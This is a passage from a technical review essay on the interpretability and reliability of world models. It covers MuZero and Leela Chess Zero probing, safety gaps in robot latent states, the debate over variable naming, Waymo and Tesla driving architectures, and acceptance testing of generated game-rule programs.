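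Training the decoder together with MuZero rewarded the hidden state for preserving the picture, so we can't infer from the clear boards how much an ordinary MuZero would keep. Training for a readable state did, however, cause little loss of playing strength.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
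| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The differences that look large probably mean little, because the Go rating moved between 919 and 1,131 with no clear trend when the researchers varied the weight on the decoder and a related setting.

The researchers also used the decoder to inspect MuZero's search. In one Gomoku tree, some branches placed a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after Black had won. AlphaZero's written rules would have ended those branches. MuZero's decoded boards became blurry in them, but its estimate of who was winning stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black's win, and the estimate still favoured Black.

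Guei and colleagues think search can tolerate such errors because it averages many estimates. If $\mu$ is the true value of a move and $\delta_i$ the error in the $i$-th estimate, the average is

$$\bar{X} = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

Averaging cancels out errors when some estimates are too high and others too low, but it can't remove a bias they share. In Go, averaging over 15 imagined steps gave much smaller errors than single estimates did. In Pong it made no difference because the errors, though small, were consistently in one direction. Running more simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

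### A model that works near familiar play

A simplified version of MuZero's training loss limits how far the model can depart from value equivalence, so perfect training would in theory produce a value-equivalent model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how close trained agents come in Breakout and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. For a given sequence of actions, the study compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real game gave.

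The predictions were accurate one or two steps ahead but became less accurate after that, even for the agent's own way of playing. They were worse for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner can't use a model to find a better policy if the model's predictions about that policy are wrong.

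He and colleagues then ran the planner's search without the learned policy that normally suggests moves. The search could find good play when it used the real game's transitions. With the learned model, it worked to some extent for the cart and failed completely in the other two tasks. This test was harder than MuZero's ordinary search because it also replaced the learned value estimates with random playouts. Still, it showed that the suggested moves also keep the search in places where the model is accurate.

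This limits what people could learn from a decoded MuZero. An inspector would most want to know what the model predicts will happen after an unusual action, and those predictions are its least reliable. The written rules of Go, by contrast, apply equally well to sensible and absurd moves.

### An exact board and hidden reasoning

Even when a system plans with written rules, its decisions may not be readable. The chess program Stockfish has always used exact rules to generate positions and search through them. For years it also scored those positions with a hand-written formula, which awarded points for things like material and king safety. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network for scoring, and they later removed the formula. A reader can still check every position Stockfish considers but can no longer look up why it scores one higher than another.

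The unreadable part is larger in Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches as AlphaZero does, but its network also plays strongly without searching, with a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network receives the exact board, with a grid for each type of piece, so nobody needs a probe to locate the pieces. People don't know how the network gets from the board to a move.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network considers future moves or just reacts to patterns. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one.

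Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers could test squares one by one. They made a small change to each position that altered the best move, then copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into the original. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) weakened the network's preference for the right first move by an average of 1.88 in log odds, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square weakened it by an average of only 0.55.

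They also found that one attention head often carries the information from the third move's destination to the first move's. When they set that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, such as a knight's jumps. They took the heads for the type of piece that would land on the third move's destination and blocked what those heads carry away from that square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

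Finally, a probe given the first move's destination identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. That figure applies only to hard puzzles that Leela solves, so it doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. Sacrifices like the knight's were also overrepresented among these puzzles, and the effects were weaker without them.

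*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles. In most types of puzzle, the fifth move's destination also influenced the first move, and a probe could read the seventh move's destination slightly better from the trained network than from an untrained one. In 609 positions with two roughly equal first moves, disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. This suggests that the network compares alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

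Other results fit less well with step-by-step planning. The important heads differed between positions that led to checkmate and positions that did not. Probes could find the opponent's replies, but disrupting the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. A hand-written search program must consider the opponent's replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles were usually obvious. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The experiments do make it hard to argue that the network reacts only to the current position, because representations tied to later moves clearly affect its choice.

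### Why Leela underrated a checkmate

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow the whole computation in a newer Leela network. They trained simpler replacements for its layers, similar to sparse autoencoders, that imitate each layer's work using a few active features at a time. Some features had clear meanings, such as "squares an enemy rook defends along its row". They then switched features off one at a time, recorded the effect on later features and on a chosen move, and connected the influential features in a diagram of how the network produced that move.

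In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Part of the diagram makes sense as chess. The mate works because a black rook does not defend h7, and when the researchers changed the rook feature to indicate that it did, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

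The more surprising influence was White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues explain that the pawn makes the queen look protected, so the network is less likely to move her. Their evidence for this explanation is much weaker than their evidence that the pawn matters, because directly weakening the feature linked to the queen's protection raised the probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with the 62-point jump.

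A program that checks every legal move for checkmate would find this checkmate immediately. The network had the same exact board but ranked the move second, and inspecting the board could not have revealed that. The decomposition revealed a cause that nobody would have thought to probe for. However, it required a detailed study of one position, and the researchers could not interpret some of the features.

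### Hazards that a robot's state leaves out

The problem of the state arises again in robots, in a form that better decoding can't solve. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied robots that judge danger from a learned state. An encoder turns camera images into that state, a dynamics function predicts how the state will change, and a classifier labels each current or predicted state as safe or unsafe.

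They identify two ways for this to fail. In an estimation gap, the state doesn't encode the hazard at all, such as the temperature of a pan. In a prediction gap, the state shows the failure once it has happened but gives no reliable warning. When engineers write the state variables themselves, a temperature they can't measure is a known unknown, and they can keep track of their uncertainty about it. A learned state may have no place for temperature, and nothing in it would alert them to the omission. (An engineer can forget a variable too, but a reader of the list could notice that it is missing.)

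In a test of the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. It succeeded in all 20 trials with a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone. The model that used only the colour camera had not learned the effect of lifting the pan, and in one test run it wrongly predicted that lifting would lead to overheating.

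In the test of the prediction gap, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The colour camera could see spilled rice but not the rice inside. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake once.

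Kim and colleagues measure an estimation gap by how much the input reduces uncertainty about present safety. If $Y$ is the label "safe" or "unsafe", $X$ is the observation and $H$ is uncertainty, the score is

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

The measure is 0 if the observation provides no information and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. A linear probe on the encoder's output is used to estimate it.

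| Input | Wax: score | Wax: probe accuracy | Rice: score | Rice: probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.22 | 87% | 0.96 | 99% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.80 | 97% | 0.22 | 84% |
| Both inputs | 0.85 | 98% | 0.97 | 99.5% |

The camera's 87% accuracy on the wax is high only because most moments were safe. It falls to 63% when safe and unsafe moments are weighted equally, and the information score is also low. That score is a lower bound, so the encoder may have kept information that the linear probe missed.

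The rice results show why a test of the present state isn't enough. A camera alone is enough to score 0.96 on that test because spilled rice is easy to see. To find the prediction gap, the researchers ran each model 16 steps ahead and checked whether it predicted the right label. The two models seemed almost equally good overall, but when they disagreed, the camera-only model was wrong about three-quarters of the time.

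To address the estimation gap, they trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. With this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The information score did not improve, since the colour images still contained little information about temperature. The robot had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not when lifting was necessary, so it generally lifted the pan earlier than the robot with infrared did, and at more variable temperatures.

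To deal with the prediction gap, the researchers made the robot more cautious instead of changing the model. They used 50 recorded spills to set the highest predicted risk at which the robot could still pour, aiming to allow about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. The limit was 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. With full bottles, each robot spilled rice in 14% of trials. With empty bottles, where pouring was harmless, the robot with touch poured 60% of the time and the camera-only robot 18%. Without touch, the robot needed a stricter limit to match the other's spill rate, and that limit also stopped it from pouring in most of the safe cases.

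## Whether a written model stays readable as it grows

An engineer who reads an entry called `pan_temperature` in a robot's written state still has to trust that its value tracks the temperature of the wax in the pan and not, for example, that of the hotplate underneath. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction behind Ruthenis's plan for readable learned models, thinks interpretability is entirely about this link between a variable and the world, and that written models only appear to provide it.

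### A diagram without its labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts from a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a garden sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. With one variable for each node, the diagram amounts to

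$$P(x_1,\dots,x_5) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\,P(x_3 \mid x_1)\,P(x_4 \mid x_2, x_3)\,P(x_5 \mid x_4)$$

Nothing in the formula refers to water. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics and code could describe a person's sleep.

| Node | Pavement | Sleep | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Season | Season | `qv7` |
| $x_2$ | Sprinkler | Room temperature | `m0k` |
| $x_3$ | Rain | Exercise | `zt4` |
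| $x_4$ | Wet pavement | Sleep quality | `b9e` |
| $x_5$ | Slippery pavement | Next day's productivity | `hh2` |

Replacing the variable names with random strings doesn't change any of the model's calculations, but a reader can no longer tell what the model is about. The model has lost its grounding, the link between each variable and the thing it is supposed to stand for.

Researchers who find that a neuron reliably responds to trees have learned what it stands for. A node labelled "tree" in a diagram might track something else, so they would have to ignore the label and work out what the node tracks. Wentworth concludes that interpreting the neuron and interpreting the node are basically the same problem. He adds that we may be lucky that neural networks are the more capable systems, because nobody assumes they understand an unlabelled neuron.

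The complaint is much older than deep learning. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope their code does. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) repeats the best-known passage, in which a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone would believe that G0034 implemented part of understanding.

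The STRIPS planner would hold up quite well under this renaming. If its `push` action were named G0034, it would find the same plan, and anyone watching the robot could see that G0034 moves boxes. Names for objects can be harder to defend. Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper mentions its discussion of how a program should represent a barn that burned down and was rebuilt. Calling a variable `barn` doesn't settle whether the new building is the same barn.

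### What remains when the names go

A reader can see from the sprinkler diagram which nodes directly influence which, even when the nodes are named with random strings. If the season has four values and every other node is either true or false, an unrestricted table of probabilities needs 63 independent numbers. The diagram needs only 17 because it rules out most direct influences. For example, once `b9e` is known, the other nodes don't help predict `hh2`. A researcher in probabilistic programming (writing statistical models as programs) called this structural interpretability and distinguished it from having informative names.

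In a working system, code also connects the variables to their data sources. Another participant in the debate noted that "season" might come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. If someone renames the "sprinkler" variable, an engineer can still trace it to the valve through the line that reads the sensor. This is the best reply to Wentworth on grounding, though the variable could be wrong, for example if the valve is open while the water supply is off.

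Even if someone replaced every name in a written Othello program with a random string, a reader could still find the line that converts the text "D3" into a position in an array, and could use the flipping rule to work out which cells are neighbours. Recovering the names from these connections would take some work, but it wouldn't require the thousands of labelled boards that researchers needed to train a probe on Othello-GPT.

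Names in a hand-written model also show what the author meant each variable to represent. If `sprinkler` turns out to represent the water pressure, a programmer can recognize the bug and knows what the variable should have represented. Nobody chose what a neuron should represent. Wentworth partly agreed with this argument. He wrote that variables in large hand-written programs also drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind, but that the problem is much worse in an automatically generated system of the same size.

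One commenter replied that this gave up the claim in the title. Wentworth answered that a fair comparison has to use the same task for both. Logical and probabilistic models can solve whatever deep learning solves, but not if a person has to write the whole structure by hand. If a computer generates the structure instead, it no longer reflects an author's intentions.

That answer was strong in 2022, but code world models have since weakened it, because a language model can choose sensible names for the variables in a long program. These names are better than random strings but less reliable than a careful programmer's. For example, in Lehrach and colleagues' closed-deck games, variables named for hidden cards didn't have to match the actual cards.

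The participants also disagreed about what "interpretable" means. One imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels and called it interpretable, because a reader can tell in advance that it will fail in autumn. Another said it was not interpretable as a tree detector, since it doesn't reliably track trees. Both descriptions are fair, because a reader can understand how the detector works and still be wrong to rely on its label.

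Even an accurate label can mislead. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The asthma variable did record asthma, but the lower risk reflected the more aggressive treatment those patients had received. Using the model to decide who needed less care would have been dangerous.

### Five parameters or a trillion

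The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title too strong. Suppose a task needs 5 unlabelled parameters with probabilistic programming and 5,000 with deep learning. The smaller model is obviously easier to read. But if the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can read either model, though the smaller one may still be easier in some technical sense. Byrnes suggested that the title should instead have said that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

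Lipton had similarly argued that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. By that standard, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A single decision may still be easy to follow when the whole model isn't. A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have $2^{20}$, or about a million, endpoints. Anyone can follow the 20 answers that led to one of them, but that doesn't show what the tree would do in unfamiliar cases. In the debate over Wentworth's post, one participant considered being able to trace a single decision a clear advantage over neural networks. Another doubted that it would help much with a tree large enough to imitate GPT-3.

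Rules can also affect each other, so a reader has to check pairs of rules as well as each rule separately. A model with $n$ rules has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 for four rules and 120 for 16. Writers face the same difficulty, which may partly explain why the programs in Schwoebel and colleagues' test became less accurate as the number of rules grew.

Some very large written models stay usable. One participant pointed to the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan image renderer and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. No one person understands everything in them, yet teams can find the part they need and change it. But each has a limited subject, and people designed its parts to be separate. Byrnes worried about a generated model of the whole world, with entries for everything from the usual colour of tyres to when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. It might be a billion times more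 complicated than the small programs researchers had shown to be readable.

Much of the disagreement disappears once these points are separated. Wentworth's random strings raise a problem of grounding, which affects a diagram with five nodes as much as one with five billion. Byrnes's comparison is about size, and a model with a trillion names would be hard to read even if every name were accurate. The argument over hand-coding is about who wrote the model, since a human author can say what a variable was meant to track and can divide the program into parts that people can follow. Written models therefore have an advantage in readability, but only if they are small or well organised and someone has checked the names against the world.

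### How much of a world fits on a list

Whether a model can stay small depends on what it describes. The entries below are rough judgements, except for the Othello count.

| World | Variables in the state | Source of their values | Cases missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 65 | The moves | None under the rules |
| Business process, such as handling orders | Tens or hundreds for each order | Records entered by people and software | Regular exceptions, such as one payment for two invoices |
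| Driving | Dozens of objects at a time, each with many attributes | Cameras and other sensors, often with maps | Rare on any one trip, but frequent across a large fleet |
| Household robotics | No clear limit | Cameras and touch, with much of the state hidden | Common, since every home and its contents differ |

An Othello program has no grounding problem internally, because the rules define what a black disc on D4 is. Some variables in business processes are nearly as clear. For example, an invoice counts as paid once the accounts record the payment. A status of "shipped" is less reliable, because the parcel may still be on a shelf. Schwoebel and colleagues simulated a software team with an exact number for its "technical debt". A real team has no instrument for measuring it, so a company using the same program would first have to decide what to count.

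Household robots are at the other extreme. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that models built on physics should in principle work better in new situations, but depend on assumptions about contact, friction and materials that are hard to identify from images. Learned states don't require anyone to specify these quantities, but they hide the physical structure that people need for inspection. A folded towel, for example, has no short list of parts whose positions describe it completely, and a camera can't show whether the inside is wet.

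### Why driving outgrew the list

Early driverless cars used written state models. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (2025), a programmer might have chosen to record each vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Such a record includes some useless facts and leaves out some that matter. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told the newsletter that engineers can't "just enumerate a set of variables" that would be enough to drive well.

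Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the company gave up its older, explicit approach even though it was much easier to debug. He called the interface between the part that sees and the part that plans "ill-defined" and said it lost information, including how uncertain the system was about what it saw. Tesla now uses one large network trained end to end, which learns to turn sensor data directly into steering and acceleration.

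Not all of Elluswamy's examples count against a written state. In one, a car crosses into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. The puddle and the empty lane would be easy to list, but the decision is hard to write down because it depends on how bad it is to drive through the water. In another, a car waits for the last of several chickens to cross a road, while a different car backs up and drives around some resting geese. Here the state would have to include what the birds intend to do, and Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, called it basically impossible to code a list of such intentions.

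In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead with a clear lane beside it. A list of objects and free space would suggest that the car can pass, but the car should turn around or take another route.

### Objects beside the network

Waymo keeps a list but does not rely on it alone. One network, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs both objects and embeddings, which are learned vectors. A second network, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as the burning vehicle. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. Training adjusts all these parts together, so in that sense Waymo's system is also end to end.

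The readable part consists of objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses it to check the car's plans during a drive, run large simulations efficiently and score the driving. Engineers who know what was in a scene can find any object the encoder missed by checking the list of objects.

However, the decoder also receives the embeddings. A correct list therefore doesn't show that the decoder used it, and an object missing from the list may still have influenced the car through the embeddings. Waymo accepts this because a list alone would discard too much information. The written state is a partial record of what the network uses, unlike the board in a chess program, which the planner has to search through.

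Tesla's network can also report vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries. Elluswamy said in 2025 that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is "auxiliary", though training on these other outputs can help the network choose the right action. To debug a driving mistake, engineers can look for errors in what the network reported about the scene. But as with a probe, a correct report of a pedestrian doesn't establish that the network steered because of it.

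| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Main sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Role of the object list | Feeds the decoder alongside learned vectors, and supports checks | Optional output for training and debugging |
| Check on board | A separate layer tests each proposed path | Two computers run copies of the network and compare results |
| Simulator | Generates sensor data from a structured scene | A network generates the next camera images from past images and actions |

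Tesla's two computers mainly protect against hardware failure, since two copies of the same network are likely to make the same mistakes. The simulators differ in how easily people can specify a test. Waymo can describe a scene as a set of objects and then generate what the sensors would record. Tesla can replay an old failure, such as a car passing too close to someone walking a dog at night, to see whether newer software leaves more room. It can also change a recorded scene so that another vehicle cuts across the car's path.

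### What each company says about safety

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that older designs made of many small modules become "unmaintainable at scale", and that "brittle human priors" are worse than data at deciding what is relevant. It also argues that newer designs, in which one network goes straight from pixels to steering, risk failures that nobody can explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had found that purely end-to-end systems couldn't meet its safety standard at its scale. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start, and that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

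Elluswamy answers the criticism that the network is opaque by citing the extra outputs and the simulator. He also argues that modular systems have limited room to improve, and that one large network avoids the problem of fixes repeatedly causing new problems. Wayve, a British company that also promotes end-to-end driving, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram, so Understanding AI suspects that the designs are more alike than the companies' marketing suggests.

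Both companies also cite road results. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than human drivers, depending on the type of crash, over more than 170 million driverless miles. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard lists more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities, with a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. The figures aren't comparable, because a person supervises the system Tesla tested. Neither set shows how much a readable state contributes to safety, because the companies also differ in their sensors, maps and operating areas.

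The case for Waymo's list therefore rests largely on the validation layer, which can reject a path that would break a traffic law or a physical limit. Some traffic laws are clear enough for a program to enforce, but the traffic code doesn't specify how quickly to slow down when another driver cuts in, so a trained network has to handle that. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, had earlier proposed a similar division between rules and a trained network.

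Waymo describes its validation layer as a separate "AI-based" system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is less like a written rulebook than it may sound. The world decoder, which proposes the path, also generates signals for validating it. If those signals and the object list both missed a pedestrian, a path through the pedestrian's position might pass every check that relied on them.

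## Whether a written model that passes its tests can be trusted

A safety check that relies on a written model inherits the model's errors, so someone has to check the model first. The usual method is an acceptance test, which compares the model's predictions with a sample of real transitions, and a stricter one is mathematical proof. A model can pass either and still be wrong in ways that matter. Lehrach and colleagues' backgammon model, for example, predicted almost every test transition correctly, but the planner using it lost most of its matches against a planner using the game's true code.

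### What a passed test establishes

Suppose that a program would visibly disagree with the real game in a fraction $\mu$ of all games. The probability that it gets through $N$ independent test games without an error is $(1-\mu)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\mu N}$. If a program passes, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

$$\mu \le \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* proves this bound for functions that infer hidden information, and the same argument works for transitions. If a program makes no errors in 2,000 test games, it should make an error in at most about 0.15% of games, however large the game is. The bound holds only if the language model did not use the test games to write or repair the program. It also covers only games like those in the test. Acceptance tests usually sample random play because it takes little compute, so the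 bound does not cover games played by a planner, which does not choose its moves at random.

Some acceptance tests don't compare the program with real transitions. OpenWorld, the framework that Schwoebel and colleagues used, accepts a program if it has the required form, runs without crashing and satisfies the world's invariants, conditions that must always hold. In their software-backlog world, one invariant might be that the number of bugs can't be negative. A program that wrongly added one bug for every five points of technical debt, instead of every four, would still satisfy it.

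When a weak 3-billion-parameter language model wrote the programs, these checks accepted every one, though each had an error in at least one branch of its rules. In one set of eight attempts, 62% of the first drafts passed, and those drafts were right on 62% of test cases. When the model could revise rejected drafts, all eight programs passed, but their average accuracy was only 65%. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that "verified" in their paper means a program respects its invariants, not that its rules are correct.

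Comparing a program with recorded runs is a stricter test, but a model can pass it without containing the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues stored 10,000 transitions and predicted each new outcome by copying the outcome of the most similar stored case. This method reproduced all eight rollouts of familiar play exactly, but got 30% of cases right on a test designed to exercise every rule.

They also had language models write the same program several times and compared the results. Across 30 programs, disagreement with the majority identified every error and raised no false alarms. Voting can't catch a mistake that most of the programs share, so they recommend it as a low-effort screen, not as proof that a program is correct.

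### A rule that random games rarely reach

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* looks for a program that passes its acceptance test and still plays badly. Such programs were hard to find in small games with complete rules. For noughts and crosses, the researcher checked a generated program in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner. In Connect Four, every extra rule that strongly affected skilled play also came up in at least 12% of random games, so a test would soon have shown that the rule was missing.

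The researcher then used the generalised chess game that Lehrach and colleagues had invented, in which two small armies try to capture each other's general on a board of 25 squares. Games played with random moves tend to end early, whereas skilled players often manoeuvre until the 100-turn limit. A game that reaches the limit is normally a draw, but the researcher added a rule that gives the win to the player with more pieces left.

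This rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. According to the paper, it decides about half of competent games, but that is hard to reconcile with the paper's counts, in which only 28% to 43% of competent games reach the limit, depending on the set-up. Even 28% is several times the share of random games that reach the limit, which is 5%.

A program that omits the rule scores 100% on any sample of random transitions in which the rule never applies. The table shows how planners using different programs scored against a planner using the true rules, counting a draw as half a win.

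| Planner's model of the game | Win rate |
|---|---|
| True rules | 49.5% |
| Hand-written program without the new rule | 40.4% |
| Generated from rules that omit it, after passing the acceptance test | 34.5% |
| Generated from the complete rules | 47.1% |

The programs in the top two rows differ only in that one lacks the rule, so the gap between them measures the effect of leaving it out. This gap, the "play cost", is 9.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 11.7 points. The generated programs without the rule did worse still, perhaps because they had other flaws.

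This kind of error barely lowers average accuracy. The program is right in at least 98% of the states its planner visits, but the states it gets wrong decide close games. If the program predicts a draw at turn 100, the planner has no reason to protect its extra pieces as the limit approaches.

The acceptance test worked whenever its sample included a game decided by the missing rule. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. All ten programs tested on samples with such a game failed. Of the other ten, nine passed.

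### How rarity turns into risk

If a rule decides a fraction $r$ of random games, the probability that $N$ independent games all miss it is $(1-r)^N$. Multiplying this by the play cost gives the expected harm from relying on the test:

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1 - \text{rarity})^N$$

"Rarity" is the probability $r$, so a lower number means a rarer rule. With the measured play cost of 0.091, the formula gives these values:

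| Share of random games the rule decides | 20 test games | 100 test games | 1,000 test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2.5% | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 0.1% | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.033 |

A danger of 0.055 means an expected loss of 5.5 percentage points in win rate. Running 100 test games removes most of the danger when a rule decides one random game in 40, but hardly any when it decides one in 1,000. In the second case, it would take about 2,500 games to bring the danger down to 0.007.

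The probability of missing the rule is exact if the games are independent, but the loss in play from missing the rule was measured in only one game with one planner. The formula also assumes that this loss stays the same as the rule becomes rarer. This was roughly true in the chess game. When the researcher raised the turn limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share for skilled games showed no clear change. If skilled players also avoided the rare situation, the loss would fall too.

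### Why more examples did not restore the rule

The formula covers only rules that the sample misses, but the language model also failed to add a missing rule after seeing games that the rule decided. Even with 54 real examples and 12 rounds of repair, the generated programs still lacked the rule. Adding 120 examples from artificial positions made the results worse overall, and with a larger model the program matched only 0.4% of the test transitions. When the researcher stated the rule in the instructions, the first draft of the program included it and the planner won 53% of its games.

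In a larger trial, two GPT-5.4 models wrote 40 programs, each starting from a sample of 200 games. Samples of that size almost always include an example of the rule, yet all 40 programs lacked it. The researcher then found that the software had been cutting off error messages before they showed the correct result. After fixing this, the researcher generated 12 more programs, and none of them contained the rule either. In nine of the 12, the model corrected nearly all the other errors.

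The instructions may explain part of this, because they presented an incomplete rulebook as the description of the game. In a side test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet considered the conflicting results and concluded that its rule of a draw at the turn limit "already matched the specification". Trusting a rulebook over a few odd records is often reasonable, but here it preserved the error. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-5.4 models, with five runs on two other models, so stronger models may do better.

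Majority voting would not have caught the missing rule, because all 40 programs left it out.

Testing on skilled games is more likely to reveal a missing rule than testing on random ones, though it doesn't supply the rule. If a rule decided a quarter of skilled games, a sample of ten would miss it only 6% of the time. If a rule came up in 2.5% of random games, a sample of ten would miss it about 78% of the time. When a test fails, people can look for a missing rule and add it to the instructions.

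### Wrong beliefs about hidden cards

In a card game, a program also has to work out what each player can see and what they can infer from it. Transition tests can't check this. Each test record contains the full state before and after a move, including every hidden card, so it would be the same whatever the players could see.

The researcher demonstrated this with a version of noughts and crosses that hides the centre square from both players. When the instructions left out the hiding rule, the generated program still predicted every transition correctly. But it gave the right view of the board in only 2% of cases and the right set of possible states in 18%. With the rule included, all three scores were 100%.

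Lehrach and colleagues check inferred histories with a separate test, which can catch errors like this. But that test also depends on which games it samples, as an artificial game called Beacon shows. Each of two players has a secret type, $t$, which is 0 or 1. They take turns choosing 0 or 1, eight times each. If a player has already made $k$ safe choices, the next safe choice is

$$a = (k + t) \bmod 2$$

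and the other choice loses immediately. A player of type 0 must therefore play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while a player of type 1 must start with 1. A single safe move reveals the player's type to the opponent. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, and a player who is right wins if the other is wrong.

Skilled players always survive to the final guess. Two random players both reach it with probability $(1/2)^{16}$, or one in 65,536. The researcher wrote a belief function that is correct until the final guess, when it reports the opposite type. It passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games, but a planner using it lost all 1,200 of its games against a planner with correct beliefs. Two planners with correct beliefs always draw.

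The play cost is exactly 0.5, so the danger after 2,000 random test games is about 0.485, almost the maximum. Replacing one of those games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the error, because four of the 8,190 checks failed.

That planner was trustworthy because it used the game's true code, which nobody has for most new worlds. Records of experts acting in the real world could sometimes take its place, though they would test only the situations that experts get into. Another method, which searched the true game for deep positions, found the error after examining 17 states. This search was unusually easy because every unsafe move in Beacon ends the game. In most games the number of positions grows too quickly for such a search to finish.

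### A proof in place of a sample

A mathematical proof about a model covers every case in it, including the rare ones. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using such proofs to establish that advanced AI systems are safe. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. If $M$ is the world model and $S$ the specification, a typical certificate would establish that

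$$P_M(\text{the AI violates } S) \le p$$

for some acceptably small probability $p$. The strongest certificates would prove that $p$ is zero.

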